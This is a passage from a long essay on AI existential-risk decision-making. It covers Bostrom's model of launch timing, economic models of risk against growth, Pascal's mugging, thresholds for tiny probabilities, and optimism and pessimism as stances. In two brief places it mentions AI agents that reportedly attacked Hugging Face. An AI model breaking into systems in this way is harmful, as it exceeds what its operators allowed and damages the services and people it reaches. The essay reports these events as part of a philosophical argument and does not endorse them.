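A person who initially puts the risk of AI doom at 50 percent should wait more than nine years to deploy advanced AI if safety improves by 10 percent a year. If it improves by only 1 percent a year, they shouldn't wait at all, because many people would die during the delay while the risk barely changed. Very fast safety progress also shortens the wait, because researchers finish most of the work early.

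Bostrom then relaxes some of these assumptions. If people care 3 percent less about each successive year, the eight-month wait in the table grows to about 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life are then worth less. Aversion to risk also lengthens most waits, and a better quality of life after the launch usually shortens them. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study it directly. In many of his scenarios it's best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying the system fully. He doesn't treat this as a policy recommendation, and in his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

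Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years is realistic, but he spreads the deaths evenly, so that 2.5 percent of people die in the first year of waiting. That would be 200 million people, more than three times as many as actually die in a year. Most people alive today are not old, and their deaths are decades away. If the same formula uses a death rate of 0.75 percent, and safety improves by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent instead of 19. The lower death rate is much more accurate for a delay of a few years, but it is too low for long waits, since today's population would die faster as it aged.

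Most of the objections in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* concern what Bostrom chose to count. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes and lets a planner decide when to operate. Many people want the world to go on after them, or want to live in a world they understand, and might therefore refuse the operation. Another critic thinks the conclusion follows almost automatically from Bostrom's assumption that humanity may risk everything to give the present generation long lives. Bostrom replies that he considers this only one part of ethics, though one worth working out, and that governments mostly favour their living citizens anyway.

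Others object that Bostrom pays too little attention to medical progress without superintelligence. He agrees that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, because people could then expect to live until a safer system arrived. Some also fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. The surgery comparison leaves these out, because the worst that can happen to Bostrom's patient is dying a little sooner.

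His model does make it hard to deny that people who want a delay need to say how much it would reduce the risk. If nobody did useful research during a pause, the risk would stay the same, and those who died in the meantime would have gained nothing from the pause.

### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes people 10 percent richer each year they run it but also has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. He asks how long they should keep it running.

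Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption. The AI in Jones's example adds 10 percent, so it is worth switching on. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the loss would equal 12 percent of consumption, and people should never switch it on. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures. Most people who worry about AI couldn't say which is closer to the truth, yet the two lead to opposite decisions.

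People value their lives more highly as they get richer, so at some point they should switch the AI off. When the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon they reach it depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of income brings the same benefit, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if they survive. Economists often assume that the benefit falls faster. Under one standard version of this assumption, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction.

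The second version limits how good money can make life. If death counts as zero and the limit is seven, the average American is already at six. In a fuller version of the model, people face the extinction risk only once. Even then, an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify at most a 7 percent risk of extinction, partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same benefit.

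If an AI that delivers 10 percent growth also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the highest acceptable risk rises from about 5 percent to 29 percent. A person who already has plenty of money may not care much about having more, but can still gain a lot from living longer. The economic case against caution is therefore much stronger when it is based on medical benefits than when it is based on growth.

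In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving them more weight can push the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If humanity can wait until the technology is safer, later generations will have their longer lives anyway, and only people who die during the wait miss out.

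Jones says his calculations leave out the possibility of delaying AI to make it safer, and apply once people can't reduce the risk any further. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a pause for safety work to the model and also lets the economy grow without advanced AI. He finds that this growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk, because people would get richer anyway.

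Delay would hurt some people more than others, which these arguments overlook by treating humanity as one person. Unlike a healthy 20-year-old, an 85-year-old probably wouldn't live through a ten-year wait for a safer system. Bostrom thinks that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* warns that laws based on exaggerated fears would stifle economies and hurt the less well-off more than elites. These are good reasons to ask such people what they want before assuming caution is in their interest. They would also need some assurance that the benefits would reach them, which can't be inferred from a growth rate or an average life expectancy.

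### The Covid comparison

Critics of AI regulation have lately compared it to the response to Covid. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some changes, are enough to deal with AI. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields, not as a single thing to regulate. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) also called for a pause on the panic instead of on AI.

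Lind's approach makes sense for many harms. If a hospital's software injures patients, a court can punish the company that sold it, and a medical regulator can check the next version. But courts can't do anything after extinction, and a general-purpose system may become dangerous inside a laboratory before anyone sells it for a particular use. Lind's position is most convincing to someone who already thinks extinction is too unlikely to plan for.

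Jones (2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the pandemic. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large. US government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

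His estimate of how much to spend depends on how much risk the money can remove. In his main example, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction at the end of the next ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, even though this only reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent and the calculation ignores future generations.

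A simpler test shows whether any spending is worthwhile. It multiplies the value of avoiding the removable risk, as a share of a year's GDP, by the effectiveness of the spending and the number of years available. Some spending is worthwhile if the result is above 1. Avoiding the risk is worth about 60 percent of a year's GDP to the people alive now, the effectiveness is 0.5, and ten years are available, so the result is 3. If the spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best level of spending would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it.

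A critic of Covid policy can accept all of this. Jones says there is little sense that the 4 percent of GDP was the right amount, and a society willing to pay a lot for safety can still get very little for its money. His calculation also assumes that AI arrives regardless and that people pay to make it safer. This supports a large research budget much more directly than a halt, which would mean lost lives and growth not included in his spending model.

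### Who gains from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules for their industry to suit themselves, often by making it harder for others to compete. Suppose a new law requires every AI developer to spend $10 million a year on compliance. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to close. Someone who gives a model away may have no revenue to pay for compliance. The public would then have fewer products to choose from and would depend more heavily on the few remaining companies, whether or not AI was ever dangerous.

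In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter for Halloween 2024 in The Batch, Ng writes that some firms training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers who release their models openly. He adds that warnings attract investors and attention, and can create business for people who help others comply with the rules. His letter establishes that these incentives exist, but not that they explain why people are worried. He concedes that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

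A rule can benefit a large company and still protect the public, so knowing who gains from it doesn't settle whether it is a good rule. Laws that keep untested medicines off the market benefit both established drug companies and their patients. Lawmakers can also reduce the harm to competition by exempting small developers, or by raising money mainly from the biggest companies. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Powerful open models are a harder problem, because nobody can recall one after its release. A rule strict enough to prevent a dangerous release would probably stop some harmless ones too, and Ng would be right to count that against the rule.

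Governments could also gain too much power. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause might require a strong control apparatus and could push the world in a totalitarian direction. If the rules exempted national security, AI research might move into military programmes with less public oversight. This is a serious problem for the asymmetry argument, which relies on people being able to recover from a false alarm. Suppose a worldwide halt brought a 1 percent chance of permanent tyranny, which someone considered half as bad as extinction. The halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by half a percentage point to offset that risk, before counting deaths or lost growth.

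Supporters of a halt can answer that powerful AI might itself allow a government or company to take permanent control, so a halt could prevent a tyranny as easily as create one. An inspectorate that several rival countries run together, with power only over the largest data centres, would be much less frightening than a single government with access to everyone's computer. But it might miss more of the dangerous work, so a halt that restricts freedom less may also do less to reduce the risk.

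## The case that the argument would justify too much

Someone who accepts every number in the asymmetry argument can still object to its form. The $20 trillion halt broke even at a p(doom) of 4 percent, but if humanity's survival is worth a million times more than that calculation assumed, the halt breaks even at 4 in 100 million. With a large enough L, any probability above zero would justify any sacrifice. Critics doubt that a sound argument could have that conclusion, and they compare the asymmetry argument to two puzzles about the French mathematician Blaise Pascal.

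### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In his *Pensées* (1670), Pascal argued that faith in God is a good bet even for people who doubt that God exists. A believer gives up some pleasures and, if God exists, gains an eternity of happiness. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so the argument works whether the chance that God exists is one in two or one in a trillion. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben (2020) lists the usual objections. People can't make themselves believe something because believing it would benefit them, and believing for personal gain seems wrong. It's unclear what an infinite gain would be. There are also many possible gods, and some might punish people who believe in the wrong one.

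A supporter of precaution might answer that extinction would be a finite loss, so problems with infinity don't matter here. Pascal's mugging is a puzzle without any infinities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is himself one of the best-known people predicting AI doom, invented it in 2007, and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger sum tomorrow. Pascal refuses, because the more the man promises, the less likely he is to pay. The mugger then says he has magical powers and can give Pascal as many extra days of happy life as he likes. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the man will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion. His wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days, so the expected gain is

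(1,000 quadrillion / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99 days

Pascal finds no mistake in the arithmetic and hands over his wallet. Hardly anyone thinks he should, but maximizing expected value seems to require it.

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of the technology industry, accused worried people of similar reasoning after debating Yoshua Bengio in Montreal in April 2026. Bengio, one of the inventors of the techniques behind today's AI, had insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take measures. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Doctorow asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" He gives the example of companies trying to build superintelligence, which have spent more than $1.4 trillion and, if another $3 trillion doesn't produce it, can always say they need a bit more. People who take precautions against a danger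 that never appears also can't tell when they've lost.

### Rival catastrophes

The many gods objection has a counterpart for AI. Leben grants that AI might destroy humanity, which would be an infinite loss. But humanity might also die out because it never built superintelligence and so couldn't deal with some other threat. If both possibilities are plausible, he argues, the two infinite losses cancel, and only ordinary harms and benefits remain. He concludes that people should build AI, since it might end poverty and disease.

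The losses cancel only because Leben treats them as infinite, which makes a 10 percent chance of one as bad as a 1 percent chance of the other. With finite losses, the odds matter again. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, puts the chance of a planet-killing asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century. A ten-year delay to superintelligence would bring at most a one in 10 million chance of dying from an asteroid that superintelligence could have stopped. If the delay lowered the risk from AI by a thousandth of a percentage point, that reduction would be at least a hundred times larger than the added asteroid risk. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are harder to dismiss, because they are much likelier than asteroids and nobody knows whether advanced AI would prevent more of them than it caused. A permanent ban would also leave humanity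 to face every such threat without AI's help.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, offer a way to tell which possibilities cancel each other out. They extend Bostrom's dialogue by adding a stranger, who points out that someone else in the alley might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Pascal has no reason to think this any less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so he can ignore both. But the mugger might also knock him out, and moving away makes that less likely. Nothing cancels out this danger, so Pascal steps back.

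By this standard, precautions against AI doom are worth considering if they are more likely to prevent it than to cause it. Testing new systems for dangerous abilities probably qualifies, but a halt that one country secretly ignores might not. Anyone who thinks a measure is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it should set r at zero, which makes the size of L irrelevant.

### Munthe's black hole

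The philosopher Christian Munthe thinks that people who worry about existential risk have no good way to decide how much precaution to take, even when the precaution works. A regulator studying a new crop eventually stops asking for more tests, because farmers are losing more from the delay than further certainty is worth. But when the possible harm is the end of everything anyone values, no delay seems too long. Munthe's *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019) compares each existential risk to a black hole that sucks in all the time and money people have, including what they need for clean drinking water and working antibiotics. Vaden Masrani makes a similar complaint about charity in *Against longtermism* (2020), warning that people could adjust the numbers in such reasoning to take money away from any cause.

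Munthe challenges anyone who accepts the reasoning to say where the spending should stop, or else to explain why they don't go to Mass as insurance against hell. The mathematician Olle Häggström answered that there are too many rival religions for the wager to support any one of them, that the evidence for hell is much weaker than the evidence for existential risks, and that people like him only want a moderate effort. Munthe replies that there are just as many imaginable catastrophes as religions, that any minimum standard of evidence would be arbitrary, and that someone who believes everything is at stake has no obvious reason to be moderate.

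Häggström's call for moderation is easier to defend than Munthe allows, because precautions usually become less effective as people spend more on them. Suppose the first $1 trillion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by one percentage point, the next by half a point, the next by a quarter, and so on. If humanity's survival is worth $1 quadrillion, the first trillion buys $10 trillion of safety, the fourth buys $1.25 trillion, and the fifth isn't worth spending. If survival is worth a million times more, people should stop after $24 trillion instead of $4 trillion, which is a lot of money but only about a fifth of what the world produces in a year. The black hole is a real danger if the value of survival is infinite, or if each further trillion does almost as much good as the last.

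Munthe suggests two limits. The first is to decide what level of safety is good enough and treat anything beyond it as much harder to justify, though he admits that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. The second, which he slightly prefers, is to set a project's stopping points in advance. He argues that people are reluctant to start a project with no end in sight and that, once they have started one, they keep finding reasons to continue. The stopping points can be somewhat arbitrary as long as they work reasonably well. A government that funded ten years of safety research and then had to justify any extension would at least have an answer to Doctorow's question.

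### Is 1 percent a Pascalian chance?

People who worry about AI usually reply that they put the odds of catastrophe far higher than the mugger's. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan describes asking people who work on AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade. They gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. None of them gave odds of one in a sextillion and argued that the stakes made up for it. Brennan's own guess is "maybe 1%", which is roughly the share of Americans who are incarcerated and 100 trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

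People routinely guard against much smaller dangers without being accused of falling for a Pascal's mugging. Lewis notes that a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Airlines still fit at least two engines, and before each take-off the pilots plan what to do if one stops.

This is a good answer to the objection that worried people rely on absurdly small chances, but it doesn't show that their estimates are right. Being comfortable with percentages doesn't help anyone tell whether the chance of something unprecedented is 1 percent or 0.001 percent.

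Suppose a sceptic puts p(doom) at one in a billion. Even if she values humanity's survival at $1 quadrillion, removing the risk completely is worth only $1 million to her. Telling her again how terrible extinction would be won't help, so a supporter needs to give her reasons to raise p, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. If these raise her estimate to 1 percent, removing the risk is worth $10 trillion to her. If he instead raised L by adding future generations until the expected loss was large enough, he would be doing what the mugger did.

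The debate about AI doom depends mostly on evidence about AI. The asymmetry explains why someone who puts the chance of doom at 1 percent should act without waiting to reach 51 percent, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the chance is 1 percent.

Brennan's reason is that the people building AI say it might kill everyone, whereas people developing malaria vaccines or electric aeroplanes would be baffled by the question. Their warnings are some evidence that the danger is worth taking seriously, even allowing for the groupthink that Brennan suspects among people surrounded by pessimists. But Brennan also says that we should only be relaxed about technologies that we know for certain won't cause extinction. Taken literally, this would rule out far too much. In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler tried to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create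 a black hole that destroyed the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but according to Leben, none of them said it was completely impossible. Anyone who wants to regulate AI but not the collider therefore needs evidence that AI is more dangerous.

The same problem can arise for extreme pessimists. Speyer points out in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* that if humanity's chance of survival is very small, people who hold on to that chance because the future could be so wonderful are also relying on a tiny chance of a vast reward.

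### One person's share

A commenter on Brennan's essay, who works in AI safety, thinks a better version of the charge is that one person can hardly change the danger, even if it is large. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, and 10,000 researchers could together remove a tenth of it, each of them lowers the risk by one in a million on average. Someone who gives up another career to join them will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

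Lewis compares this to voting. In an election with tens of millions of voters, the chance that one vote decides the result can be below one in a million, but voting can still be worthwhile because the result affects the whole country. He also warns against judging small risks one at a time. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking carries an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. Someone who dismissed that risk and crossed this way once a day for 50 years would have a better than one in eight chance of serious injury.

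The objection therefore hardly matters for governments, which decide on a whole research programme or treaty and can judge it by its total effect. It matters more to a person choosing a career. Another commenter on Lewis's essay says that the effect of a year's safety research is the product of perhaps five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If all five are ten times too high, a researcher who thought she was lowering the risk by one in a million is lowering it by one in 100 billion. She would then save about 0.08 of the people alive today in expectation, rather than 8,200.

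Donors face the same difficulty. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, in a passage that Thorstad (2025) quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. At that minimum, if the catastrophe is extinction and only people alive today count, the spending would save an expected 82,000 lives, at about $12,000 each. A health programme that saves a life for $5,000 would be better value. But Greaves and MacAskill also count future people, which changes the comparison completely.

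### Whether tiny chances may be ignored

One response to Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero, which Bradley Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He also considers the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it first lands tails and the prize doubles with every head. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected value would pay everything she owns to play, and would very probably win very little. Monton concludes that people who always maximise expected value will needlessly end up poor and close to death, and that they should disregard very small chances however much is at stake.

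He has to say how small is small enough. Thorstad lists his threshold with two much older ones, proposed by the mathematicians Condorcet and Borel. The table compares all three with some of the chances discussed so far.

| Chance or threshold | Roughly |
|---|---|
| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| Monton's threshold | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| Borel's threshold | 1 in a million |
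| One safety researcher prevents extinction, in the example above | 1 in a million |
| Condorcet's threshold | 1 in 100,000 |
| Brennan's guess for extinction within ten years | 1 in 100 |

Under all three thresholds, Pascal can refuse to give the mugger his wallet, but a 1 percent chance of extinction is too high to ignore. The thresholds lead to different conclusions about the individual researcher, whose chance of making a difference is far above Monton's threshold but below Condorcet's.

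Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that ignoring tiny chances leads to worse problems than accepting them. Fanaticism is his term for preferring a tiny probability of enough value to a modest certainty. A 99 percent chance of saving 10,000 people looks better than saving 1,000 for certain. Multiplying the chance by 0.99 and the number of people by ten gives a gamble that looks better still, and so does each repetition. After about 3,700 steps, the chance of saving anyone is one in 10 quadrillion. A person who would still rather save the 1,000 must have refused one of the steps, and so must think that no number of extra lives could make up for a very slight fall in the chance of success.

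Wilkinson also argues that avoiding fanaticism can make people's choices depend on events they can't affect. Suppose someone thinks that extra happiness matters less the more of it the world has already contained. Before deciding whether to fund a project with a very small chance of saving billions of lives, she would need to know how happy people were in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson has since defended this argument against critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

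Thresholds like Monton's have a further problem. Cibinel (2023) argues that any exact procedure for ignoring small chances either still produces fanatical verdicts or leaves people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find that every theory has at least one of three uncomfortable consequences. It sometimes lets people risk everything for a tiny chance, makes them refuse a slightly less likely prize however big it is, or allows preferences with no consistent order. They find the same for losses as for gains, so a theory designed only for catastrophes has the same problem.

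Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues more modestly that evidence is often too coarse to distinguish one very small probability from another, and that there is then sometimes good reason to round the probability down to zero. This lets us dismiss the mugger's claim but still take asteroids seriously, because astronomers have the observations to support a very small figure. It seems the most sensible of these positions for practical purposes, though people can still disagree about whether the evidence about AI is good enough to support a number.

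### Thorstad on the size of the future

This dispute matters most to people who have a low p(doom) and whose estimate of L is enormous because it includes future generations. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks they greatly overestimate the stakes. Suppose humanity has a 20 percent chance of dying out in every century. On average, it would survive four more centuries. Removing this century's risk entirely would raise that to five. With a risk of 1 percent per century, the averages are 99 and 100. In both cases, making this century perfectly safe adds one century, because the risk returns in the next.

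Bostrom's estimate of 10 million billion future lives depends on humanity lasting another billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction would have to average about 1 in 700,000 per century. Anyone who accepts the estimate and thinks the risk is now several percent therefore needs what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. In the versions behind the largest estimates, the risk is very high today, falls to a ten-thousandth of its present level or less within a few centuries, and stays there for a million years or more. Thorstad finds this implausible and thinks nobody has given enough evidence for it.

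The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell answers in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that the hypothesis can matter even if it is probably false. If it has a 1 percent chance of being true, the expected number of lives falls from Bostrom's 10 million billion to 100 trillion, still about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. To show that little is at stake, a critic would have to show that the chance is vanishingly small.

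Thorstad objects to assuming the 1 percent probability without justifying it. He invents a rival hypothesis in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. That future would be dreadful, but nobody should give it a 1 percent chance just because they can't rule it out. Countless stories about the far future contradict one another, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. He adds that people who assume a 1 percent probability tend to do so repeatedly. If the case for a huge future depends on six separate claims, and each is 1 percent likely given the others, then the expected number of future lives falls from 10 million billion to 10,000.

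Chappell replies that he was explaining how expected value works, not defending a particular probability, and that Thorstad can't just assume his own low starting point is the reasonable one. David Mathers, a commenter on their exchange, adds that a long period of safety is much more believable than Carol's dictatorship, because people generally want to avoid disasters and might work towards safety. He is probably right that the time of perils is more plausible than the dictatorship, but that isn't enough to justify giving it a probability of 1 percent. Anyone who uses that figure to justify great sacrifices should be able to say where it comes from.

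Thorstad's arguments about the distant future don't make the deaths of eight billion people any less bad. Someone with a p(doom) of 10 percent can accept them and still have ample reason for precautions. They are a much bigger problem for someone with a p(doom) of 0.01 percent who supports a worldwide halt for the sake of future generations.

### Doctorow's counter-offer

Doctorow ends with a wager of his own. He thinks limited liability corporations are already artificial life forms outside human control, which spy on people and bend governments to their will. Bengio wants to build AI as an international public good that anyone can inspect. Doctorow proposes first building free, open and auditable replacements for the mostly American software that the world now depends on. If this breaks the power of the big technology companies, they may no longer be able to build a dangerous AI. He promises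 to help fight the danger if it remains.

The work would be useful even if AI doom was never coming, so a false alarm would do very little harm. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1 percent and shares Doctorow's view of the companies could happily accept the offer. But it only works if there is time to do things in his order. Irving expects the next two to ten years to be decisive, and replacing the world's software could easily take longer. Doctorow can accept the delay because he doesn't believe that current methods will lead to intelligence at all. He wrote that in April 2026, three months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Readers who worry about doom would want him to rely on more than his own estimate. They could still support the parts that serve both purposes, such as letting outsiders audit what the companies build, without agreeing to leave the rest until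 later.

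## Optimism and pessimism as attitudes to act on

People who have the same p(doom) can still take different stances, meaning policies of acting, hoping or speaking in a certain way. One may warn everyone she meets, while another thinks that dwelling on disaster does more harm than good.

A lot of the criticism of "doomers" is about their stance. Critics say gloomy talk makes people give up or draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Either effect would be a reason for less gloom even if the gloomy forecast were accurate. It would also be a harm that the asymmetry argument leaves out, since its supporters mostly try to win precautions by warning people.

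### Expecting success and working for it

In The Roots of Progress' *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, distinguishes two kinds of optimism. Descriptive optimism is the expectation that things will go well. Prescriptive optimism is the decision to work at making them go well, whatever the prospects. A doctor who gives her patient a 20 percent chance of recovery is a descriptive pessimist, but if she does everything she can to save him, she is also a prescriptive optimist. Evidence couldn't refute her decision to try in the way it could refute her forecast.

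The economist Paul Romer makes a similar distinction in *Conditional Optimism*. He likens complacent optimism to the mood of a child who expects presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child planning a treehouse, who knows she'll need wood, nails and help from her friends. Someone who expects AI to turn out fine because earlier technologies did is a complacent optimist. A conditional optimist might think it will turn out fine if researchers learn to control it first, and could easily have a p(doom) of 50 percent.

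Conditional optimism still includes a forecast that the work would succeed if people did it. A child who expects to build a treehouse is mistaken if there is no wood to be had. Crawford's prescriptive optimism is a resolve to try, so bad news undermines it less, but trying takes time that could be spent on other things. Someone who was almost certain that nothing could prevent AI doom might reasonably prefer to spend her remaining years with her family.

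### Beliefs that help make themselves true

The American philosopher William James thought that hope could sometimes be justified before the evidence was in. He imagined a climber in the Alps who can only escape from a ledge by a dangerous leap. If the climber trusts himself, he'll probably make it, and if he hesitates, he'll probably fall. Suppose confident climbers clear the gap 80 percent of the time and frightened ones 40 percent. Either forecast would be accurate if he believed it, so he may as well believe the one that makes him more likely to survive. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James wrote that "faith in a fact can help create the fact". He allowed people to believe ahead of the evidence only when the choice was important, unavoidable, and impossible to settle by evidence.

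James was answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, whose best-known example is of confidence that does harm rather than good. A shipowner has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends emigrants to sea in it. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. His confidence did not make the ship any safer, but it let him avoid paying for repairs. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

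Optimism about AI can be like the climber's or the shipowner's, depending on what people are optimistic about. If they are confident that researchers can learn to control advanced AI, more of them will fund that research or go into it, which makes success more likely. But people who are sure AI is already safe have less reason to check. Pessimistic predictions can also lead people to prevent the predicted harm, which is what Jonas wanted from prophecies of doom.

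The philosopher Karl Popper called optimism a duty. He thought nobody can know whether the future will be good or bad, because it is open and everyone is partly responsible for it. In *The Myth of the Framework* (1994), he wrote that our duty is "not to prophesy evil but, rather, to fight for a better world". Jonas thought people should do both. Their views differ less than they seem to, because Popper was objecting to prophecies that treat the future as settled. "AI will kill us all" is such a prophecy, while "AI will kill us unless we stop building it" leaves the future open and includes a way to prevent that outcome.

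The physicist David Deutsch, who admires Popper, defends this optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) by arguing that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He thinks people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how, so every problem is soluble, although new ones will always turn up. He rejects both what he calls blind optimism, which is carrying on as if one knew that nothing bad would happen, and blind pessimism, which is avoiding everything that nobody has shown to be safe. In his view, standing still isn't safe either, because it leaves people without the knowledge they'll need for the next danger.

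Deutsch's view counts much more against a permanent ban on AI than against a pause in which researchers learn something. But a soluble problem can still go unsolved until it's too late, and Irving expects the basic questions about AI to stay open until about then. Deutsch's optimism may also give people more to fear from AI. If knowledge lets humans overcome almost any obstacle, a machine that gains knowledge faster than they do could overcome almost anything they put in its way.

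None of this gives a probability of doom. Attitude has the most influence where the evidence is least conclusive, and people who use the Hurwicz rule, a formal method for such cases, must state their optimism as a number.

### Does talk of doom make people give up?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that repeated predictions of catastrophe make it harder to prevent. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he asks why anyone who believes humanity is finished would give up fossil fuels or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks so grim that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. He complains that few writers on technological risk consider how the "drumbeat of doom" affects their readers.

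Pinker has since made a similar case about AI. In September 2026, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes AI doom seriously, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that the dangers of AI are real but that "doomerism may be counterproductive". He wants to keep AI safety separate from AI doom, a distinction he returned to that November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). So he doesn't oppose every precaution, and he objects to the doomers partly because he thinks they harm the cause of safety.

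The break-even formula helps show when a high p(doom) would lead to fatalism, because it includes both p and r, the share of the risk that a precaution removes. Suppose someone puts p(doom) at 10 percent and thinks a safety programme would remove a tenth of that risk, or one percentage point. She then reads a frightening book that raises her p(doom) to 50 percent. If she still thinks the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, it would now remove five percentage points, and she has five times as much reason to support it. But if she also comes to think the programme would remove only a hundredth of the risk, it would remove half a percentage point, and she has less reason to support it than before she read the book.

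So Pinker's worry applies much more to warnings that make the danger seem unstoppable than to warnings that only make it seem likely. The survey he cites doesn't distinguish between the two. It also can't show that believing in doom made anyone selfish, since people who already kept to themselves may have been quicker to expect the worst. Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley, who published the survey's results in 2015, found that almost 80 percent of respondents agreed that people need to transform their way of life to create a better future. About half agreed with the statement about looking after themselves and those they love. More than a quarter must therefore have agreed with both, and they don't seem to have given up.

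In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter “Existential Threats”*, the philosopher Émile Torres answers Pinker that writers on existential risk have thought about their readers' morale, and quotes Bostrom saying that the aim is "not to wallow in gloom and doom" but to find ways of surviving. Torres also finds no data behind Pinker's claim, taken from the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, that fear of collapse is a major reason why Americans aren't happier. Torres suggests from personal experience that fear might instead spur people to protect the future. One scholar's experience is thin evidence, but people can react to fear in different ways. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now*, Pinker (2019) replied to another of Torres's attacks that he had quoted a line about humanity being "screwed" to introduce the subject of "fatalism and its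 dangers", and hadn't meant to misrepresent its author.

Pinker and Torres also disagree about the millennium bug, a flaw that made some old computer programs read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent about $100 billion on fixing it, and almost nothing went wrong. Pinker compares the programmers who took the credit to a man selling elephant repellent, because many countries and small businesses had done nothing and had no trouble either. That is good evidence that much of the money was wasted. Torres cites a *New York Times* report that some of the danger was real, and that the work helped American financial markets reopen quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, even this false alarm had some benefit. Comparing prepared and unprepared countries may be impossible for AI doom, because one country's failure could kill everyone.

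Pinker concedes in the same chapter that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. A forecast isn't false just because it depresses people. Its effect on them matters when deciding how to talk about it, but someone who hid her real estimate to keep up morale would be making other people's decisions for them.

### "Are you just pessimistic?"

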